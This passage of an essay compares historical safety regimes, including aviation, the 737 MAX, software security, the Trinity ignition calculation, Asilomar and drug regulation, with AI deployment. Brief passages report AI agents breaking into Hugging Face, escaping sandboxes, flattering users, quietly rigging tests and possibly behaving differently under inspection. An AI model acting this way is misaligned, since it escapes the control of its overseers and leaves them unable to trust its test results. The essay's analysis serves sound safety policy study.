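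Aviation is the best case for deferral because thousands of such corrections together made flying much safer. Barak gives a hundredfold fall in deaths per kilometre over 50 years. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead measured the risk of death per boarding, which fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, about a 39-fold improvement.

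Investigators helped make flying safer by looking for the causes of accidents. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. Flight recorders preserve evidence even when everyone on board dies.

Sharing reports of near misses helped too. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction to descend. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach some weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The US government then set up a confidential reporting system. NASA ran it so that pilots would not have to report their errors to the regulator that could punish them.

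But aviation has always tried to prevent problems as well as fix them as they appeared. Before a new airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to show that any failure likely to destroy it is extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Accident investigators find the problems this process misses, and their findings become requirements for the next design. People who cite aircraft to support iterative deployment are therefore citing an industry that also requires manufacturers to show that each new model is safe before it enters service.

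### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 American Airlines was about to buy many fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus, Boeing's main rival. Designing a new aircraft would have taken Boeing years, so it fitted bigger engines to the 737. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual did not describe it. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had left much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

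In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. By December the FAA had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the American ban lasted 20 months.

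Aviation met most of the conditions for leaving safety problems to be fixed later. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the harm was visible, investigators had a good idea of the cause within weeks, and a regulator had the power to act. The second crash happened because Boeing and the FAA thought the planes could safely keep carrying passengers until the repair was ready.

### Software

By the early 1970s, computer scientists were warning that outsiders could break into shared computers. In 1988 a student's program spread by itself to several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Software companies still released products first and secured them later. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that this was rational for each company.

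One company often dominates a software market, because people want the program that everybody else uses and find it expensive to switch. Suppose two companies are developing rival operating systems, and the winner will earn $1 billion. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning, but the winner will have to spend $50 million on repairs later, so each expects to earn $475 million. A company that spends six more months on security while its rival rushes might see its chance fall to 20 per cent, and its expected earnings to $200 million. If its rival takes the extra six months, a company expects to earn $760 million by rushing, but only $500 million by taking them too. Each company therefore expects to earn more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush, however much their insecure software costs customers.

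Anderson gave other reasons. An operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, and security makes their work harder, so its maker has an incentive to add security only after winning them over. Customers also won't pay extra for secure software because they can't tell it from insecure software, just as buyers in Akerlof's used-car market can't tell good cars from bad ones.

He gave the example of who bore the burden of proof when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal. In America the bank had to show that the customer was wrong, while in Britain the customer had to show that the bank was wrong. British banks grew careless and suffered a wave of fraud. American banks spent less on security but more effectively, because they paid for their own mistakes.

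A series of fast-spreading attacks in 2001 finally made large customers complain. In early 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company stopped most work on Windows for about two months to look for flaws. It later began to release repairs on a fixed day each month and to install them automatically. These changes helped make computers that install updates promptly much harder to break into than computers were in 2001.

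A patch protects only the computers that have it. In May 2017 malicious software called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. It used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

Patching also removes flaws one at a time. In 2019 Microsoft said that about 70 per cent of the security flaws it fixed each year were errors in how programs handle memory, and that this share had hardly changed in over a decade. Programmers had known about such errors since the 1970s. Google had more success with Android by writing more of its new code in programming languages that prevent most of these errors. Their share of Android's security flaws fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. This partly supports Russell's view that a safe design can do what repairs cannot.

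There is no realistic hope of finding every flaw in a large program by testing, as Anderson illustrated with an example like this one. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which shows up once in a billion hours of use. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests it for ten million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1 per cent of the flaws, so the defender has probably missed the one the attacker found.

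Leveson's paper from the early 1990s describes what can happen when software controls dangerous machines. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the usual mechanical safety locks because they trusted the software to do the same job. Patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some died, before the company put hardware protection back. Leveson also criticises a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. Aircraft makers relied on this method, but in experiments the teams' programs did not fail independently. Bowkis and colleagues worry that many AI systems used to check a new one may not fail independently either.

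### What made correction fast or slow

| | Steamboat boilers | Leaded petrol | Airliners | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Could people see the harm?** | Yes | Hardly, outside the factories | Yes | Often late or never |
| **How far did one fault spread?** | One boat | Nearly everyone | One aircraft, or one model | Every computer running the program |
| **Could people find the cause?** | Slowly | Only with decades of research | Usually | Usually the flaw, less often the attacker |
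| **Was there a regulator?** | A weak one from 1838 | None that would act until the 1970s | From 1926 | Not for most products |
| **How long did correction take?** | 36 years | 74 years in the United States | Months or years per fault | Days or months per flaw, decades for some types |

Visible harm alone did not make steamboats safe. For decades people disagreed about why they exploded, and nobody could make owners act on what researchers did know. Airliner safety improved faster because investigators could find the cause of a crash and regulators could ground the aircraft. The people harmed by leaded petrol didn't know it, and the company that sold the additive paid for the research.

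The cost of correction also mattered. Ethyl's business was the additive itself, so fixing the product meant giving it up, whereas Boeing could repair the MAX and keep selling it.

### How closely AI resembles them

Some AI failures are easy to see once somebody looks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there were records, a victim and a public outcry. Flattery and quietly rigged tests are more like lead, since each does a little harm to many people who never connect it with the product. Lead was also hard to study because almost every American child born around 1970 had too much of it, which left few unexposed children for comparison. If nearly everyone takes advice from the same few AI models, researchers may have the same difficulty measuring how that advice affects people's judgement. They would do better to start such studies now, with money that does not come from AI companies.

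Like a fault in other software, a fault in an AI model is present in every copy. AI companies have an advantage over Microsoft in 2017, because most of their customers use a model that runs on the company's own computers, where the company can replace every copy at once. It can't replace copies that people have downloaded or stolen.

Finding the cause of an AI incident is possible, but harder than in aviation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the middle of an incident and varied the evidence in front of it, much as engineers at Farnborough pressurised a Comet in a tank. The Farnborough tests produced a crack that anybody could inspect, but Anthropic still has not traced the biased reasoning it found to a single cause. AI companies have also mostly investigated themselves. Boeing's part in certifying the MAX is a reason to want outside investigators with a right to the records and a duty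 to publish what they find.

Steamboats' failure rate fell while the number of deaths rose, so a falling failure rate is not enough to show progress on safety. An AI agent that misbehaves half as often as last year's will do far more harm in total if people give it 17 times as much work. Companies usually publish the rate of failures in tests, which does not measure total harm.

Unlike a boiler, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being inspected. The nearest precedent is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, which contained software that recognised official emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. But people had written that software and could be made to explain it, while a model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it to.

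### Warnings that were right, and false alarms

These four histories are a poor guide to how often leaving safety for later works, because writers choose them for their drama. Steamboats and leaded petrol are famous for the deaths and damage they caused, and aviation for its success. Writers rarely cover products that went on sale with a few minor faults and were fixed by the next year, though there must be a great many of them.

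The European Environment Agency published a larger collection of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, with 14 in 2001 and about 20 more in a second report in 2013, including one on leaded petrol. Asbestos is a typical case. A British factory inspector reported its harmful effects in 1898, and Britain banned the last common type about a century later.

This sample is wider, but it is still selective. The agency was looking for ignored warnings, so it mostly found ones that were right. A fair test would also count false alarms.

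In a chapter of the 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They concluded that only four were clear examples of governments regulating a risk that did not exist. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it, and in some, no government had regulated anything. This suggests that false alarms are rarer than critics claim. The count doesn't show how often warnings in general are wrong, because people don't complain about warnings that everyone ignored and forgot. It also leaves out useful products that companies never developed because they expected a ban.

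False alarms can do real harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing illness. Caution can also delay a country's progress. Leveson notes that people blamed strict rules for the slow spread of electricity in Britain in the late nineteenth century, although British engineers replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries.

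A warning therefore needs stronger evidence when acting on it would require a greater sacrifice. Removing most of the lead from petrol cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon, so even a modest chance of harm to children was reason enough to do it. Delaying more powerful AI by several years could require a far greater sacrifice, because treatments could arrive later and developers could lose ground to rivals, and evidence like Henderson's might not justify that by itself. But many of the measures that would have helped in 1925 were cheap, especially the independent follow-up studies that the committee requested but the government never funded.

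## The first atomic test, gene splicing and medicines: safety required first

The makers of leaded petrol never had to prove it harmless before they sold it, but since 1938 American drug companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe. Biologists once stopped some of their own gene-splicing experiments until they had assessed the danger, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb had to satisfy themselves that testing it would not kill everyone on Earth.

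### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, one of a small group of physicists planning the atomic bomb in Berkeley, California, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. Teller feared that the bomb might heat the air enough to start this reaction, which would then spread until the whole atmosphere had burned.

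Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Still, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided to keep building the bomb, in case Germany was building one, and to calculate the risk in the meantime. The check added almost no delay, because only the explosion had to wait for the answer and the bomb would not be ready for three years.

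Hans Bethe, an expert on nuclear fusion, soon found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski made better calculations at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. In 1946, a year after the first test, codenamed Trinity, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument as Los Alamos report LA-602.

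Konopinski and his co-authors compared how fast burning air gains energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy through X-rays. Its electrons give off these X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air instead of heating it. They called the loss divided by the gain the "safety factor". At any value above 1, the fire loses energy faster than it gains it and goes out. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Konopinski and his co-authors therefore assumed a rate about as high as the size of the nuclei would allow, which exaggerated the danger.

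Even then, the safety factor stayed above 1, though it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. The real margin was much larger, because a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. Heating enough air to 100 billion degrees would have taken the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In the 1950s, after many nuclear tests had already taken place, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction and found it even less likely than the report had assumed.

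People often repeat that Compton accepted odds of about three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and its retellings differ. Nautilus gives three in a million, while Horgan gives slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, LA-602 provides no basis for calculating a probability.

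But an argument that something is impossible can contain a mistake. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance of a serious error in the calculation, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bomb would ignite the air if there was such an error. The risk was then 1 in 100,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is 23,000 expected deaths. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks people should have demanded an error rate below 1 per cent. He doubts that the physicists achieved it, because Los Alamos scientists later made a mistake of this kind. In 1954 they assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

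The comparison with Castle Bravo is a little unfair. Its designers needed an accurate prediction, whereas Konopinski and his co-authors only had to show a wide margin of safety, so a threefold error would hardly have mattered. A more serious concern is that they could have overlooked a reaction. They admitted that some other kind of burning might conceivably sustain itself, and called further work "highly desirable".

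Ord's complaint about who did the checking is harder to answer. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider reviewed the calculation, so it received less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The people doing it also wanted their country to have the bomb. Bethe said that even Compton never saw his figures. Ord suggests that a separate team could have analysed the problem independently and another could have made the strongest case for not going ahead. Both would have needed few resources and could have been done in secret. But a handful of scientists in one country would still have decided for everyone else, which Ord thinks they arguably had no right to do.

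### Biologists stop their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A scientist at another laboratory rang to say the experiment was too dangerous. Berg told Discover magazine that he had been annoyed and had told the caller "to go to hell", but had then decided he couldn't be certain the experiment was safe.

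Techniques for making recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, soon became easy enough for many laboratories to use. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked other scientists to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg recalls that the request dismayed many scientists but that everyone complied.

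The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them American scientists, met at Asilomar in California. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) reports that sixteen journalists attended. The scientists had very little data on the risks. They agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out four levels of containment and lists some experiments that nobody should do yet.

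| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside |
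| High | Changes that could make an organism severely harmful | Air locks, showers, filtered or burnt exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous germs, toxin genes | No existing precautions good enough |

People who worked with germs already knew many of the physical precautions. The newer idea was to alter the bacteria so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Participants thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that researchers test the weakened strains before relying on them. They also wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in.

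The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued binding guidelines for its laboratories in 1976. Its scientists then tested one of the worst fears about gene splicing by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than by itself. NIH relaxed its rules in several steps from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

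Berg writes that by 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The people who had called them harmless in 1975 were right, and the moratorium probably prevented no disaster. It delayed most researchers by only some months, though those whose work needed the higher containment levels waited longer for suitable laboratories and bacteria. Human insulin made by altered bacteria went on sale in 1982.

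Critics objected more to who had made the decision. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes that the scientists at Asilomar were writing rules for their own work and that public interest groups took no part. Berg replies that scientists earned the public's trust by raising the danger themselves and letting reporters watch them argue about it. He also admits that they did not want to leave the rules to others. He defends the conference's decision to set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, saying that both were still far in the future. He was too relaxed about weapons, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to genetically engineer more dangerous germs, and no agreement among American biologists could restrain it.

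Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried another way of deciding. In 1976 its city council held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents from outside the field studied the question. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The review delayed the scientists further, but people who had nothing to gain from the research had now agreed to it.

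### Medicines

In 1937 the American company Massengill dissolved sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the company's laboratory approved the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance. The law did not require a toxicity test, and 105 patients died, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*.

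The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over drug safety. It could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs that contained alcohol. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The recovered gallons would have killed roughly 4,000 more people if they had been as deadly as those six.

The deaths hastened the passage in 1938 of a stronger drug law that had stalled in Congress, according to FDA's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). The law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and they could normally start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

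That law kept thalidomide off the American market. Companies sold this sedative in Europe and elsewhere from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies. When an American firm applied to sell it in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence until the danger became known. The drug still harmed some American babies because the firm had given doctors samples to try on patients.

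The thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass a stricter law in 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. This was an odd response, since the existing safety law had already blocked thalidomide and nobody had complained that the drug didn't work as a sedative.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the new requirement cost. American companies had introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman calculated that patients lost far more by going without effective new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. The law probably wasn't the only cause of the decline in new drugs, because drug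 research also became less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, though by less.

Patients who die waiting for a good drug are easier to overlook than the identifiable victims of a dangerous one, and they may never learn that the drug existed. Suppose that five of 100 new drugs are dangerous and would each kill 1,000 people before being withdrawn, while the other 95 would each save 100 lives a year. An extra year of testing that catches all five would prevent 5,000 deaths, but delaying the good drugs would cause 9,500. If the good drugs each saved only 50 lives a year, the delay would cause 4,750 deaths and be just worthwhile.

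People with AIDS drew attention to the delay in approving drugs in 1988, when they demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters because they expected to die before the trials ended. In 1992 the FDA created a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases, on condition that companies finish their trials afterwards. But drugs approved this way may turn out not to work. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, was approved through this route in 2011 and stayed on sale until 2023, more than three years after its follow-up trial had found no benefit.

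*Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Companies still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before approval, so this is a better argument for testing quickly than for skipping tests.

### What made it possible to insist on safety first

In each case, people could say what harm they were looking for. Medicines had the widest range of possible harms, since a new drug might injure any organ, but doctors can see that a patient is ill without having predicted the illness. Some dangers from AI are equally definite, such as the computer break-ins that Russell's red lines would forbid. But other misalignment goes unnoticed, and AI has no equivalent of a doctor's examination to reveal it.

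Someone also has to be able to enforce the wait. The US government ran the atomic bomb project itself, NIH could stop funding a laboratory that broke its gene-splicing rules, and the FDA can keep a drug off the market. A wait would be fairly enforceable for AI too, because only a few companies can build frontier models, and they need enormous data centres that a government can find. No equivalent of the FDA regulates these companies, but legislators could create one.

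Competition is a bigger difficulty. Drug companies selling in America all face the same regulator, so none can get ahead by skipping trials. The biologists in 1974 were competing mainly for discoveries, with little money yet at stake. Berg doubts that another Asilomar would succeed where economic self-interest and entrenched opposition are strong, and both are strong in AI.

The scientists building the bomb could not impose safety rules on Germany, but their finding that a bomb would not ignite the air applied to German bombs too, because nitrogen behaves the same way everywhere. If they had found that the danger was real, stopping their own project would not have protected anyone from a German test. Their best hope might have been to warn the Germans. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction might continue without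 limit. By his own account, which Ord quotes, Speer received no final answer.

AI developers could face the situation the physicists escaped. An untested drug sold abroad mostly harms people abroad, but a badly misaligned system could do damage far beyond the country that built it. Even enemies could benefit from sharing evidence of the danger, since a system its developers can't control threatens them too, but the evidence would have to persuade a rival that suspects a trick.

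The condition AI most clearly lacks is an agreed test. Konopinski and his co-authors understood the physics well enough to assume the more dangerous case wherever they were uncertain and still get a reassuring answer. No existing theory of neural networks lets anyone calculate a comparable limit on what a model might do.

Drug regulators have no such theory of the human body either, so they rely on trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate is very probably below 1 in 1,000. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of patients. A trial that size has only about a one in four chance of revealing an injury that affects 1 patient in 10,000, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Trials work because a pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently,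 and testing more copies of it does not solve that problem.

Asilomar is the more useful precedent, because the biologists had no agreed test at first. They relied on containment, started with strict rules and did experiments to see whether they could relax them. AI companies have borrowed some of this approach. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, which resemble Asilomar's four containment levels.

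Containment is harder with AI, though. A weakened bacterium doesn't look for a way out of the laboratory, but AI agents have already found ways out of their sandboxes, and a more capable model may find an exit that earlier ones missed. The biologists could also relax their rules because they knew what result would be reassuring, namely mice that stayed healthy. AI companies and regulators can't do the same until they agree on what result would justify giving a model more freedom, and they haven't.
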